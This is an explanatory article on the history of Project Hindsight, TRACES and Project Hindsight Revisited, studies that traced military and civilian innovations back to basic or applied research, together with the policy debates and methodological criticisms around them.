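# Project Hindsight, TRACES and the tracing of innovations back to research

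## The 1960s dispute over paying for basic research

Project Hindsight and TRACES were American studies of where new technology comes from. The Defense Department began Project Hindsight in 1965 and used it to study twenty weapons and other pieces of military equipment. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the research in American universities, sponsored TRACES, which appeared in 1968 and covered five civilian innovations. Both used retrospective tracing, in which investigators started from a finished technology and worked backwards to the research it had used. They reached nearly opposite conclusions about research done without a practical goal.

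The studies grew out of a dispute over federal spending on basic research. For twenty years federal agencies had spent increasing amounts on such research, believing that technology depended on it. By the early 1960s some members of Congress and some Pentagon officials wanted evidence for that belief.

### What the budget words meant

Federal statisticians divided spending on research and development (R&D) into three kinds by purpose. Basic research is done to understand a subject more fully, with no particular application as the goal. Applied research is done to gain the knowledge required to meet a recognized practical need. Development uses existing knowledge to produce materials, devices, systems or methods, including the design and testing of prototypes.

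Basic and applied research are hard to tell apart because they can differ only in intention. A chemist who measures how a family of molecules absorbs light in order to understand the molecules is doing basic research. If she makes the same measurements to find a dye that won't fade, she is doing applied research. The funder's intention may also differ from the researcher's. A physicist may study a crystal out of curiosity while the Navy supports him in the hope of better sonar, so anyone who counts basic research has to decide whose intention to record.

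The Defense Department had its own numbered categories, which it formally adopted on 7 June 1962, according to *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), the study's final report, from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering. The *Report of the Panel on Research and Exploratory Development* (1967), from the Defense Science Board, a group of advisers to the Pentagon, gives a rough conversion between these numbers and the NSF's terms.

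| Category | Name | What the money paid for | In the NSF's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Research | Science in fields that bear on defense | About three quarters basic, the rest applied |
| 6.2 | Exploratory development | Work to show that a new device or technique is feasible | Almost all applied research |
| 6.3 | Advanced development | Hardware for experimental trials | A small part applied research, the rest development |
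| 6.4 | Engineering development | Design of a system for use by the armed services | Development |

"Research" had a slightly different meaning in a defense budget than in an NSF table, and much of the work the Pentagon funded under budget category 6.1 was applied.

In fiscal year 1965, by the NSF's definitions, the Department of Defense spent $263 million on basic research and $1,488 million on applied research, out of $6.8 billion for all R&D and a total budget of $50.5 billion. Basic research therefore took a little under 4 percent of R&D spending and about half a percent of the total budget. Spending on basic research had risen from $111 million in 1958, while spending on applied research had roughly quadrupled over the same seven years. But basic research spending barely grew between 1964, when it was $260 million, and 1965.

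### Bush's claim

The case for this spending went back to Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which organized American civilian scientists for weapons work in the Second World War. In July 1945 he sent the president a report, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, on what the government should do for science in peacetime. He called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress."

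Bush argued that new products, medical treatments and weapons rest on new principles, which come from basic research that scientists pursue without thought of practical ends. He held that industry won't pay for enough of this research, because a company can't tell in advance which results will be useful or whether it or a competitor will profit from them. He also thought the United States could no longer rely on Europe for its basic science, as it largely had before the war. He concluded that the federal government should pay, mostly through universities, and let scientists choose their subjects. Later writers called the view behind this argument the linear model, in which knowledge flows from basic research to applied research, then to development, then to a product.

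The claim had two useful consequences for anyone drawing up a budget. A cut in basic research would do no visible damage for years, but the country would later lack technology as a result, so one year's good results did not justify spending less. And since nobody could know which projects would prove useful, a project could be funded on scientific merit alone, without promising a practical result.

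The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 further strengthened the case for government support of research. According to Bridger's *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (2011), President Eisenhower responded by calling for a resurgence of American science and bringing leading physicists into the White House as advisers, and many of them used their influence to encourage such support.

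The weakness of Bush's argument is that it's very hard to prove wrong. If a field of science has produced nothing useful in fifteen years, its defenders can reply that the use will come in thirty. The advisers on the Defense Science Board panel, who firmly supported research, more or less admitted this. They had no doubt that science would be useful in the future, but they called their faith "intrinsically unprovable." "How can one measure the impact of missing the boat?" they wrote, and they asked the reader to suppose that the United States had never supported work on molecular beams or on electrons in solids, the fields behind the laser and the transistor. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened without a piece of research. They worried that a competitor would have developed the laser and the transistor first, which is a narrower claim than that nobody would have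 developed them at all.

### Who wanted proof

Before 1940 there was little debate over military spending on research. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering gives four reasons: the armed services took little interest in science, they had almost no contact with the universities where most research was done, the sums were too small to need managing, and the services usually paid for research out of the development program that needed the answer, so its purpose was clear. The last reason matters most for the later dispute, because once research had its own line in the budget, somebody had to defend that line on its own. By the Office's estimate, military spending on research in science and technology, a broader category than basic research, rose from about $115 million in 1945 to about $1.5 billion in 1963.

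Doubts came from several directions. The Office collected them as five challenges, which it phrased as propositions that evidence might support or undermine:

1. NASA and the NSF already support so much research of use to the Defense Department that the government could make significant cuts in the defense research budget.
2. Basic research is producing results faster than anyone can digest them, circulate them or put them to use.
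3. The Pentagon should select research projects with the management methods that it already applies to large and costly weapon systems.
4. Significant parts of the research program are near the point of marginal returns, where more money buys little more knowledge of value.
5. Defense money for research in universities keeps the best professors away from their students.

The proposal to rely on NASA and the NSF used Bush's reasoning against the military. If basic science produces general knowledge open to everyone, it shouldn't matter which agency pays for it, and the Pentagon could let others do so. To counter this, the department had to show that it had needs no other agency shared, or that research funded by other agencies seldom ended up in weapons. That is a historical question, which one can try to answer by examining actual weapons and finding out who paid for the research used in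 them.

The demand for stricter selection ran into a different difficulty. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961, had made cost-effectiveness analysis the normal way of choosing between weapons, by comparing estimates of what each option would achieve and what it would cost. Applying this method to research requires an estimate of the benefit before the work begins, and according to Bush, nobody can supply one for basic research. Either the method didn't suit basic research or Bush was wrong, and in 1965 neither side had much evidence beyond favorite examples.

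Universities had the most to fear from the outcome. By the summer of 1967 the House Appropriations Committee wanted most of the cuts in category 6.1 to fall on them. The Defense Science Board panel put the department's contracts with universities proper at about $100 million. The department had already taken $9 million of that for Project THEMIS, its program to build up new research centers at universities, and the panel expected Congress to remove as much as $12.8 million more. The panel denied that other agencies could fill the gap. NASA was cutting its graduate traineeships, and NSF and Atomic Energy Commission funding for individual investigators was barely growing. The panel called the complaint about neglected students "wholly specious," arguing that graduate students learn their trade by doing research.

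The panel conceded that nobody had a quantitative theory of how much basic research was enough, so it turned to a comparison with industry. Companies in technically competitive fields, such as electronics and communications, spent a larger share of their income on basic research than makers of food or textiles did. The panel reasoned that the Defense Department, which also had to make its own products obsolete quickly, should follow the technically competitive companies and give at least half a percent of its budget to basic research. That meant about $500 million for category 6.1 in fiscal 1968, against $414 million the year before. The panel acknowledged that the comparison was partly circular, because defense contracts made up a large part of those companies' business. Even without that flaw, comparing spending levels can't show what the spending achieves. Colonel Raymond Isenson, the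 Army officer who directed Project Hindsight, assisted the panel and wrote three of its appendices.

### Harold Brown's memorandum of 6 July 1965

Project Hindsight formally began with a memorandum from the physicist Harold Brown, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering and the Pentagon's senior R&D official. He sent it to the assistant secretaries for research and development in the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. He apparently had in mind a House Appropriations Committee report from the previous month, which had questioned the management of defense research and its overall payoff.

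Brown's office had been preparing for a year. Chalmers Sherwin, his deputy for research and technology, had overseen trial studies. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little had examined the management of past research, and a group of the department's own staff had traced the origins of the BULLPUP, an air-to-ground missile. The trials convinced the office that tracing was feasible, at least for learning about management.

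Brown set two objectives for the study. The first, as the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering worded it, was to "identify and firmly establish" the management factors associated with research programs whose results had been used. The second was to measure how much more cost-effective current weapons were than their predecessors, and how much of that increase the department could credit to its own investment in research in science and technology. A predecessor is the older weapon with the same role, such as the torpedo that a new torpedo replaced. Brown asked the services to lend some of their most able and experienced people and to give the request high priority.

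Both objectives reflect a customer's point of view. Research counts toward the first only if somebody has used it, and toward the second only to the extent that it made a weapon better or cheaper than the one before. The comparison with the earlier weapon leaves out any knowledge that both weapons rely on, however important. A ballistic missile relies on Newton's laws of motion, but so did the missile it replaced, so those laws explain none of the improvement.

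That was a sensible way to find out what the department had got for its recent spending, but it was less suited to showing whether technology needs basic science, which was not part of either objective. People remember the study for its comparison of basic and applied research, which came from the way the investigators later sorted their findings.

### What the NSF stood to lose

The NSF owed its existence largely to Bush's report. Congress created it in 1950, after five years of argument over his proposal, to support basic research and the education of scientists. Other agencies could justify the science they paid for by their missions. NASA was trying to reach the Moon, the Atomic Energy Commission developed reactors and bombs, and the Pentagon could say that radar required physics. The NSF had to argue more generally that research done with no use in mind turns out to be useful anyway.

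The NSF would have inherited work under the proposal to move defense research to civilian agencies, but the proposal rested on the assumption that weapons designers drew on general science. The NSF depended on the same claim. If the Pentagon's own engineers looked for such use and found little, their findings would undermine that claim with evidence from the largest buyer of technology in the country.

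Congress also tightened its oversight of the NSF with a law of 18 July 1968, which replaced the agency's permanent authorization with a yearly review. The law also let the NSF initiate and support applied research at universities and other nonprofit institutions for the first time. Leland Haworth, the NSF's director, presented the change as an endorsement in the National Science Foundation's *Eighteenth Annual Report for the Fiscal Year Ended June 30, 1968* (1968), and promised that applied work wouldn't come at the expense of fundamental science. He quoted Senator Fred Harris as saying that no American investment in any field had brought greater returns than scientific research, though Harris's statement included no calculation.

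Haworth argued from examples, such as the NSF's many years of support for George Wald of Harvard University, who studied the chemistry of the pigments in the eye. The research improved scientists' understanding of how the eye turns light into a nerve impulse and of what causes color blindness, and Wald shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1967. Because the example starts from a success, a reader can't learn from it how many other grants led nowhere, or how many useful things owe nothing to such grants. To find out how many useful things owe nothing to them, one has to choose the useful things first, without knowing their origins, and then trace them back.

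Nylon stockings, which the chemical company DuPont put on sale across the United States in 1940, can be traced back to basic research. Chemists under Wallace Carothers first made nylon in a DuPont laboratory in 1935, by which time their managers had pressed them to look for a textile fiber. In 1930, a member of the same group had found that he could draw a related material out into strong threads, though it melted too easily to be used in clothing. Carothers had started this work in 1928, when DuPont hired him to do fundamental research and let him pick his subject. He wanted to settle whether substances such as rubber and silk consist of very long chain molecules, as the German chemist Hermann Staudinger had proposed in 1920.

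How much of nylon a study traces to basic research depends on its look-back period, the number of years before the finished technology from which it accepts evidence. Evidence from 1934 onward shows chemists working toward a product. Evidence going back to 1920 also includes a professor's theory about molecules and Carothers's first years at DuPont, when he was free to follow his curiosity and the company hoped to profit from the results.

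## What Project Hindsight found and how it was received

The Project Hindsight teams examined twenty weapons and other pieces of equipment and documented 710 RXD Events (short for "research or exploratory development"), each a new idea together with the first work that tested it. Colonel Isenson, the project's director, estimated that a longer search would have found two or three times as many. He classed 91 percent of the events as technology and 9 percent, about 64 events, as science. Nearly all of the science was directed research, done to solve a stated problem. Only two events, or 0.3 percent of the total, were undirected research, done to extend knowledge with no assigned problem.

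The table sorts the events by what guided the people who did the work. The shares come from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering and add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding.

| What guided the work | Percent of events |
|---|---|
| Science: a defense problem | 7 |
| Science: a problem outside defense | 2 |
| Science: no assigned problem | 0.3 |
| Technology: general-purpose parts and materials for defense | 27 |
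| Technology: a proposed weapon or an experimental version of one | 41 |
| Technology: a weapon already in engineering development | 20 |
| Technology: a purpose outside defense | 3 |

The undirected share depends partly on how Isenson treated Bell Telephone Laboratories, where physicists invented the transistor. He classed all eight events in the transistor's history as directed research because the laboratory as a whole worked toward applications, whatever the individual physicists had in mind. If he had classed all eight as undirected, the number of undirected events would have risen from two to ten, still only 1.4 percent of all events.

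The teams could trace less than 16 percent of the technology events to science done after 1935. Isenson attributed the rest to nineteenth-century theory, to trial and experiment, or to inventions that needed no scientific explanation. His list has no obvious place for theory from the first third of the twentieth century. Quantum mechanics, which physicists worked out in the 1920s and which the transistor depends on, counts as older science under the 1935 cutoff, as do Newton's laws.

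Directed research took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took twenty or more. The longer figure is weak evidence because it rests on only two undirected events. If it is roughly right, though, it helps to explain why the undirected share was so low. The teams traced science back no further than 1935, and work on the BULLPUP missile began in 1954, so undirected research had at most nineteen years to reach that weapon. For the C-141 transport aircraft, whose development contract dates from 1961, it had at most twenty-six.

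### What the count gave equal weight

Sherwin, who had overseen the trial studies, and Isenson thought their most significant finding was that weapons improved largely through the combined effect of many innovations, as they wrote in *Project Hindsight*, a 1967 article in the journal *Science*. Only a tenth of the innovations behind an improved weapon existed when engineers designed its predecessor, ten to twenty years earlier. The M-102 howitzer, the simplest weapon in the study, drew on five to seven events, among them a better steel and a way to weld aluminum. These gave it about 40 percent more range than its predecessor and made it light enough for a helicopter to carry. Going from the MINUTEMAN I missile to the MINUTEMAN II took about fifty events.

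Hindsight counted every event equally, so the welding method counted as much as any step toward the transistor. Isenson defended this by imagining a missile guidance computer with transistors but also large, leaky capacitors and lead storage batteries. The transistors would be worthless in such a machine, so he reasoned that every advance a weapon used was essentially equally valuable to it.

That argument works for a single weapon, where removing any necessary part spoils the whole, but it doesn't work across weapons. Isenson himself identified four bodies of research as important because so many weapons relied on them. They were the mathematics of separating signals from noise, the components of inertial guidance (which steers a missile by sensing its own motion), rocket engines and propellants, and transistors and other miniature electronic parts. A percentage of events can't show that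 some research contributed to more weapons than other research did.

Isenson nevertheless based a budget calculation on the count. Among events the Defense Department paid for, the median science event cost about $60,000 and the median technology event about $45,000. He concluded that if the only purpose were to gain knowledge for weapons, the science budget should be about a tenth of the technology budget. The Pentagon's research budget was actually about a third of its exploratory development budget.

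He did not recommend cutting research to match his ratio. He thought much of what the department funded as research was technology by his definitions, and the ratio left out the life and social sciences. The low yield could equally mean that science takes longer to become useful than the study allowed, in which case a budget based on recent use would deprive the weapons of the 1980s of the research they needed.

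### Two new approaches, and the textbook

Across all the weapons, the teams found only two cases in which recent science gave engineers a fundamentally different way to reach an objective. The first was the transistor and related solid-state devices, which use small pieces of semiconductor to perform the functions of vacuum tubes. The second was the thermal battery. Its electrolyte is a solid salt that conducts electricity only when a heat source melts it, so the battery can sit in a stored missile for years and then deliver power almost at once.

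Elsewhere scientists mostly explained what engineers were already doing. An engineer would have a process or device that worked up to a point, and a scientist would find out why, which helped the engineer improve it. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering said this was usually the most useful role of science.

Radar clearly depends on Maxwell's equations, the nineteenth-century laws of electricity and magnetism, yet the teams found few events that led back to fundamental physics. Isenson argued that this was because engineers rarely use a scientific law in the form a scientist would state it. Instead, they use an algebraic formula they learned as students, or look up a value in a table or graph.

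In 1967 Sherwin and Isenson argued mainly that undirected science enters technology on a large scale as codified knowledge, meaning results that others have organized into general theory, textbooks, handbooks and university courses. A single new finding from undirected research seldom goes straight into a weapon. They also said that their results did not call into question the value of undirected science over fifty years or more, a period the study had not covered.

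Some of the teams' findings about engineers fit this view. About nine in ten of the contributors whose background they knew had a degree in science or engineering. Many of the textbooks that engineers used most were at least fifteen years old. Isenson also cited a Denver Research Institute study of commercial firms, which put textbooks and handbooks two to five years or more behind the state of the art. He found that engineers reached their most productive period ten to fifteen years after graduating. With these delays, even a result that went quickly into a textbook would take twelve to twenty years to affect a weapon through an engineer's education, which is most of the look-back period.

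Users learned of 53 percent of the research events through published reports and 45 percent through personal contact. For new designs, personal contact accounted for 79 percent, and formal meetings played almost no part. Isenson wanted the department to pay for regular surveys that would pull recent research together in a form engineers could use.

Sherwin and Isenson offered the codified-knowledge explanation to account for a gap in their data. It is plausible, but no count supports it. The teams looked only for what was new, so they had no reason to trace a handbook formula back to the people who first worked it out. The explanation also makes it hard to use the data as evidence against undirected science, much as Bush's appeal to long delays had made it hard to count a bad year against it. Testing the explanation would require tracing the knowledge in handbooks back to its sources.

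### Answers to the Pentagon's critics

The study had more direct evidence on the five challenges to defense research, starting with the proposal to rely on NASA and the NSF. The Defense Department had directly funded 85 percent of the events, and companies that worked mainly on defense had paid for another 9 percent, often with income from earlier defense contracts. Other federal agencies, state governments and foreign governments together had funded less than 2 percent.

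Isenson compared this with the country's spending on science and technology. He estimated that from 1945 to 1963 the department spent about $10 billion and everyone else spent about $6 billion. If weapon designers had drawn on all this work in proportion to spending, close to 40 percent of the events would have come from work the department did not fund, but only 6 percent did. He concluded that the department had needs no one else would meet.

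He allowed that the comparison was rough because other agencies and industry spent significant sums only from the late 1950s. Even directed research had a lag of nine years, so much of their work could not have reached weapons designed around 1960. The teams' method may also have favored the department, since they began with a weapon's engineers and asked each person where an idea had come from, and those engineers would know their own suppliers best. Neither point seems large enough to explain the gap between 6 and 40 percent, but both make it less impressive.

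Critics had also complained that science was producing results faster than anyone could use them. Isenson replied that more than 80 percent of the events had probably contributed to three or more applications outside the study. This did not answer the complaint about unused results, because the teams had looked only for results that had been used.

His reply to the charge that research was near the point of marginal returns has a similar gap. He estimated that the events behind the twenty systems, including the work of making them ready for use, cost about $600 million, or about 6 percent of what the department had spent on science and technology since the war. That is an average over all the spending, so it doesn't show what the last million dollars bought.

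The teams' findings also bore on whether research could be managed the way the Pentagon managed weapon systems. They looked closely at a sample of important science events and found a pattern in which a scientist and his peers knew about each other's work but disagreed sharply about whether his approach was any good. The scientist broke with them, found money elsewhere, and turned out to be right. Isenson took this as an argument for keeping many sources of funding for every field, so that one office's skepticism couldn't stop a project. But a study of successes includes only the dissenters who were right, and many others may have left their group, found new money and got nowhere.

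The 23 universities that did most of the department's academic research awarded 25 percent of American doctorates, but they had trained half of the people with doctorates who contributed to the events. Isenson took this as evidence against the claim that defense money was harming students through neglect. It does suggest that the students weren't badly harmed. But the department presumably gave its money to strong universities, which would have produced capable engineers without it.

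### Did need come first?

Brown had asked which management factors lay behind research that was eventually used, and Isenson stressed most that useful research began with a recognized need. In 61 percent of the events, the researchers were trying to meet a requirement of a particular weapon or a proposed one. In another 27 percent, they were working on a general need shared by a class of weapons, such as better propellants. More than 85 percent of the technological events came after a group concerned with applications had defined the problem. The technical initiative, however, came from the group doing the work in 72 percent of cases. Ideas that arose spontaneously inside an organization led to fewer than one event in ten.

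Engineers discovered many of the needs only when they tried to build the weapon. About 41 percent of the events for the LANCE missile and 60 percent of those for MINUTEMAN II took place after development had started. In at least three programs, including LANCE, the department had gone ahead after being wrongly assured that the necessary knowledge was already available. Isenson thought designers had extrapolated too optimistically from experience. The Mark 56 and 57 naval mines went through a longer experimental stage first, and their events were spread much more evenly over the years.

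The evidence from universities seemed to support this as well. Their science and technology centers, such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory at the California Institute of Technology, received less than a quarter of the research money that went to universities. But three quarters of the events the teams credited to universities came either from these centers or from programs with a clear mission.

Research prompted by one military need could end up serving others, as the NAVAHO missile shows. When the Air Force began the program, neither guidance nor propulsion was good enough for the missile it wanted, so it set generous technical goals and let researchers pursue several approaches at once. The Air Force cancelled NAVAHO in 1957, before it entered service, but other weapons made wide use of what the researchers had learned, and Isenson held the program up as a model.

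Claims that need drives innovation became common in the following decade. In 1979 the economists David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg criticized them in "The influence of market demand upon innovation," which reviewed Project Hindsight among other studies. Their main objection was that the researchers had confused need with demand. Economists define demand as the amount people will buy at each price, which one can try to measure. Needs are not limited in this way, because people would like any number of things that nobody can make, and anything they do adopt must have met some need. An investigator who starts from a successful product and looks for the need behind it will therefore always find one.

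They also argued that a need can't explain why an innovation came when it did, or why that innovation came and another did not. Soldiers have always wanted to see in the dark, but the Army's Starlight Scope, which amplifies faint light, didn't reach them until 1965. Any explanation of that date has to include what physicists and engineers had learned to do by then.

This objection seriously weakens Isenson's finding that 88 percent of the events had a defense need as their object, because the teams started from weapons, which somebody had by definition ordered. It affects the 85 percent figure less, since that figure concerns whether engineers defined the problem before the creative work was done. But there is no record of the problems that engineers defined and researchers failed to solve, so nobody can say whether a clear request makes research more likely to succeed. The evidence on motive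 also rested on memory, sometimes of work done twenty years earlier, and Isenson acknowledged that researchers often found it hard to say just what had prompted them.

Mowery and Rosenberg's article has been cited more often than the study it criticized. By 2019, it had more than 1,600 citations on Google Scholar, while Sherwin and Isenson's 1967 article had a little over 260.

### The reception, 1966 to 1971

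Most readers first learned of the results in 1966, when Sherwin and Isenson published an interim report. In the 18 November issue of *Science*, Daniel Greenberg, who covered science policy for the magazine, reported that a draft had circulated among the federal agencies before publication. He wrote that the NSF and the Office of Science and Technology, the White House's science office, had expressed concern about the return the draft credited to the Defense Department's spending on basic research. He also noted that the conclusions had changed.

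Two weeks later Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, devoted an editorial to the project, and Sherwin and Isenson's own article followed in June 1967. Scientists responded with what the historian Edwin Layton, writing in 1971, called a spate of indignant letters. Many of them tried to show that basic research had contributed more to technology than the teams had found. Layton thought the letter writers had missed the point and should have asked how science and technology act on each other. The NSF responded to Project Hindsight with its own study, TRACES.

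The department distanced itself from its best-known figure. In the preface to the final report, dated October 1969, the Office stated that "the study did not examine the role of basic science" and affirmed its strong commitment to basic research. The report's summary warns readers not to take any finding as a rejection of very fundamental research. It argues that people who only wanted a smaller, more rugged amplifier would hardly have invented the transistor without knowing the theory of electrons in solids.

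The transistor argument is fair, and it agrees with the idea of codified knowledge, since a physicist could learn the theory from courses and books. The claim about not examining basic science is harder to accept, because the same report has a finding, under its own heading, on the most useful role of science, and it counts the events that came from research done purely to extend knowledge. It would have been more accurate to say that the teams examined the role of recent basic science and found very little of it. The public couldn't make this comparison until September 1970, because the department restricted the final report's distribution until then.

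Karl Kreilkamp's "Hindsight and the Real World of Science Policy," a 1971 article in *Science Studies*, described how the account of the methods had changed from one version to the next. Such changes matter a good deal because the best-known result amounts to two events out of 710. Even the final report describes undirected research in more than one way. In one place it is research that starts with a scientist observing something and ends with a report to other scientists. In another it is a small task, usually by one or two investigators, that is not clearly part of a program coordinated by an agency with a mission. The transistor work was classified by the kind of laboratory where it was done. The same work could pass one of these tests and fail another.

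### Project Hindsight Revisited

The Army returned to the method in 2004. Thomas Killion, its senior science and technology official, asked for studies of how successful weapons had come about, partly because the original project had impressed him. Three researchers at the National Defense University compared four weapons with their predecessors: the Abrams tank with the M-60 Patton, the Apache helicopter with the Cobra, the Stinger antiaircraft missile with the Redeye, and the Javelin antitank missile with the Dragon. They summarized the work, known as Project Hindsight Revisited, in 2006.

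*Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems* (Lyons, Chait and Long, 2006) was a much smaller study than Project Hindsight. It took a year and a half, while the original took four years and more than one hundred people. It relied on interviews and correspondence and did not try to identify every technical advance.

They also counted a different unit, the "critical technology event", which was any idea, model, analysis or decision that had a major effect on a weapon's development. It could be a manager's choice, such as giving the Abrams a gas turbine engine when a diesel would have served, or even a concept that never went into the weapon. The table gives the counts and the share of events that Lyons and colleagues attributed to each source. "Other" covers universities, foreign governments and management decisions.

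| Weapon | Events | Government laboratories | Government and industry jointly | Industry | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrams | 55 | 55% | 18% | 13% | 14% |
| Apache | 44 | 43% | 20% | 30% | 7% |
| Stinger and Javelin | 35 | 17% | 25% | 50% | 8% |

The total of 134 fits the table, although the same summary elsewhere lists 46 events for the Apache. Across all four weapons, government laboratories were responsible for about 40 percent of the events, industry for 28 percent, and the two jointly for about 20 percent. In the original project, the military's own laboratories and industry each contributed roughly 45 percent, and there was no separate category for joint work.

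The authors recommended that the Army keep strong laboratories of its own. They had some stake in the matter, since Lyons had once directed the Army Research Laboratory and Chait had been chief scientist of the Army Materiel Command. In the table, though, they didn't give the laboratories the leading role everywhere. For the missiles, companies drew on long experience with earlier models, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military research, played a large part in the Javelin. DARPA's Tankbreaker program paid for the design of infrared detector arrays that capture a whole scene at once, which the missile needed to recognize its target.

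Lyons and colleagues agreed with the 1969 report on most matters. They too found that most technological research was aimed at a problem, that personal contact was very important for spreading knowledge, and that the Defense Department had paid for nearly everything. They also tried to determine how mature each technology was when work on it began. More technologies were at the laboratory stage than were ready for trials in realistic conditions, but they warned that their method was poorly suited to the question.

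They disagreed with the earlier report about basic research. Isenson had described science mainly as a source of explanations, but they held that basic research directly supplies the foundations of weapons, usually well before a weapons program begins. Most of their events came from the later stages of development, but they cautioned against reading this as evidence that basic research matters little. They had deliberately left out older science by comparing each weapon with its predecessor. They pointed out that they could have traced the tank's infrared sights back to the quantum theory of the early twentieth century and found events throughout that period.

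Their position on basic research is therefore a judgment about work they excluded from their count. Chait, Lyons and colleagues (2007) repeated it as advice in *Enhancing Army Science and Technology*, a book based on the same studies, where they listed basic research among the investments that would continue to benefit the Army.

Lyons and colleagues' most detailed example was the M829A1, a tank round that fires a long rod of depleted uranium through enemy armor. Engineers designed it after years of research on the chemistry of propellants, the strength of composite materials and the way a rod penetrates a target. Lyons and colleagues called the early part of this work basic research, but they used the term for research on a particular problem as well as research done from curiosity. Isenson would have classed work on a stated problem as directed research, so the example does not contradict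 his finding that undirected research contributed very little.

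## TRACES: five civilian innovations traced over a longer period

TRACES ("Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science") was the NSF's response to Project Hindsight. It followed the research behind five civilian innovations as far back as the 1850s and classed about 70 percent of the important work as non-mission research, meaning research done to gain knowledge without regard to its application.

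### The contract and its purpose

The NSF gave the contract to the IIT Research Institute in Chicago, a contract research organization tied to the Illinois Institute of Technology. The research institute's staff worked closely with the NSF's. The main volume, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), has 160 pages of case histories, charts and analysis. A second volume with the same title (1969) has 68 pages of working papers, including the references for each case.

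The investigators wanted to support the theory that an innovation is the capstone of a broad pyramid of knowledge, in which every block of research underneath is necessary. They also wanted to learn who had done the research, when and where.

The National Science Foundation described the project in its annual report for fiscal 1968, while the work was still under way. It said that people recognized the role of basic research in modern technology but had seldom studied it in detail. The investigators would trace the connections between end products and their "broad underlying base of fundamental research." In this wording, the NSF took the existence of the base for granted and left the investigators only to describe it.

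The NSF had been looking for other ways to justify its budget. Federal agencies were adopting the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System, which required them to relate their spending to measurable results, and the NSF found it very difficult to define a simple measure of its output. It hired the RAND Corporation to try the system on chemistry, and RAND concluded that economic methods of dividing research money were still very hard to apply. Abt Associates, a consulting firm, spent two years on models for valuing individual projects in solid state physics, but the NSF did not yet know whether the models were valid. A historical study was easier because nobody had to predict the benefits of research.

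Growth in federal support for university science was also slowing. It averaged 18.1 percent a year from 1963 to 1966, then fell to 6.3 percent in fiscal 1967 and an estimated 3.3 percent in 1968.

### The five innovations

**Magnetic ferrites** are ceramics that contain iron oxide and behave as magnets. Unlike iron, they barely conduct electricity, so they lose little energy when a magnetic field changes quickly. In the 1950s, computer makers built memories by threading thousands of tiny ferrite rings onto wires. Each ring stored one digit as the direction of its magnetization.

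**The video tape recorder** let television stations record programs on magnetic tape instead of film. A television signal contains frequencies about two hundred times higher than those in sound, so with the fixed recording head of a sound recorder, the tape would have had to run impractically fast. Engineers at Ampex, a California company, solved this by mounting four heads on a drum that spun across a slow-moving tape, and demonstrated the machine in 1956.

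**The oral contraceptive pill** went on sale as a contraceptive in the United States in 1960.

**The electron microscope** forms images with a beam of electrons, which can reveal much smaller details than light can. Ernst Ruska and Max Knoll built the first in Berlin in 1931, and the German company Siemens began selling them at the end of that decade.

**Matrix isolation** is a laboratory technique that George Pimentel's group at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced in 1954. Chemists freeze short-lived molecules inside a solidified unreactive gas, such as argon, near absolute zero. The molecules can't reach one another to react, so chemists have time to study them.

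Two of the five innovations, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are research tools. Scientists invented them and were their main early users. One would expect such tools to come out of research, even if products like cars or refrigerators did not, so including them in a list of five made a high share of non-mission research more likely from the start.

### How the investigators built a tracing

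A separate team worked on each innovation. It identified the fields of research that the finished product had drawn on. Within each field it picked out and dated key events, the research or development that it judged important to the innovation. It plotted these events on a chart that ran from the earliest event to the point of innovation, with lines showing how one piece of work had led to another. The investigators called these charts tracings.

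Each team also sorted its events into three kinds. The table paraphrases the definition of each kind and gives an example from the development of the video tape recorder.

| Kind of event | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-mission research | Motivated by the search for knowledge and scientific understanding, without special regard for application | Working out why some materials stay magnetized |
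| Mission-oriented research | Done to gain information for a specific application concept, before anyone builds a prototype or designs the product | Finding out how a tape could hold the high frequencies of a television picture |
| Development and application | Building prototypes and doing engineering design to demonstrate a specific product or process for the market | Building the Ampex machine with its spinning heads |

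The ferrites chart begins in 1895 with non-mission research on the chemistry of crystals. It then covers work on telecommunications, ceramic materials and the theory of magnetism, with gaps of many years between some events. The work was done in company laboratories and public institutions in several countries. Events are most frequent in the 1930s, when researchers were developing several kinds of ferrite. The chart ends in the early 1950s with the use of ferrites in computers.

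The historian Edwin Layton noted in 1971 that in some TRACES cases, mission-oriented research or development had prompted later non-mission research, which often proved crucial to the innovation. For example, engineers at Philips, the Dutch electrical company, had already developed useful ferrites when the French physicist Louis Néel published a theory of their magnetism in 1948. His theory then helped other researchers design better ferrites. Such cases fit badly with a pyramid in which the science at the bottom has to come first.

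### Shares, timing and institutions

Later writers usually count about 340 key events and classify roughly 70 percent as non-mission research, 20 percent as mission-oriented research, and 10 percent as development and application. The official abstract from the IIT Research Institute has no percentages. Its main conclusion is that in all five cases non-mission research "provided the origins" from which science and technology could advance toward the innovation. This is a weaker claim than the 70 percent figure, since non-mission research could be the origin of every innovation and still be a small part of the work.

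The investigators also measured how long before the innovation each event had taken place. The table gives approximate shares.

| Years before the innovation | Share of non-mission events | Share of mission-oriented events |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 to 30 | 40% | 16% |
| 10 to 20 | 15% | 24% |
| Less than 10 | 15% | 38% |

Non-mission research was most frequent twenty to thirty years before the innovation, and mission-oriented research in the final decade before it. A study limited to that decade would leave out about 85 percent of the non-mission research.

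The shares also allow an estimate of what the investigators would have found over a shorter period. Of every hundred key events, about 70 were non-mission research, and 30 percent of those, or 21, took place in the last twenty years. So did about 12 of the 20 mission-oriented events. If all 10 development events did too, the total is 43, and non-mission research makes up nearly half. The long period therefore accounts for part of the 70 percent figure, but non-mission research would still have been the largest category without the older events.

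The Second World War probably affected the timing, because governments put large numbers of scientists to work on practical problems, and the war fell within the twenty years before every innovation on the list except the electron microscope. The investigators acknowledged the influence of wartime research.

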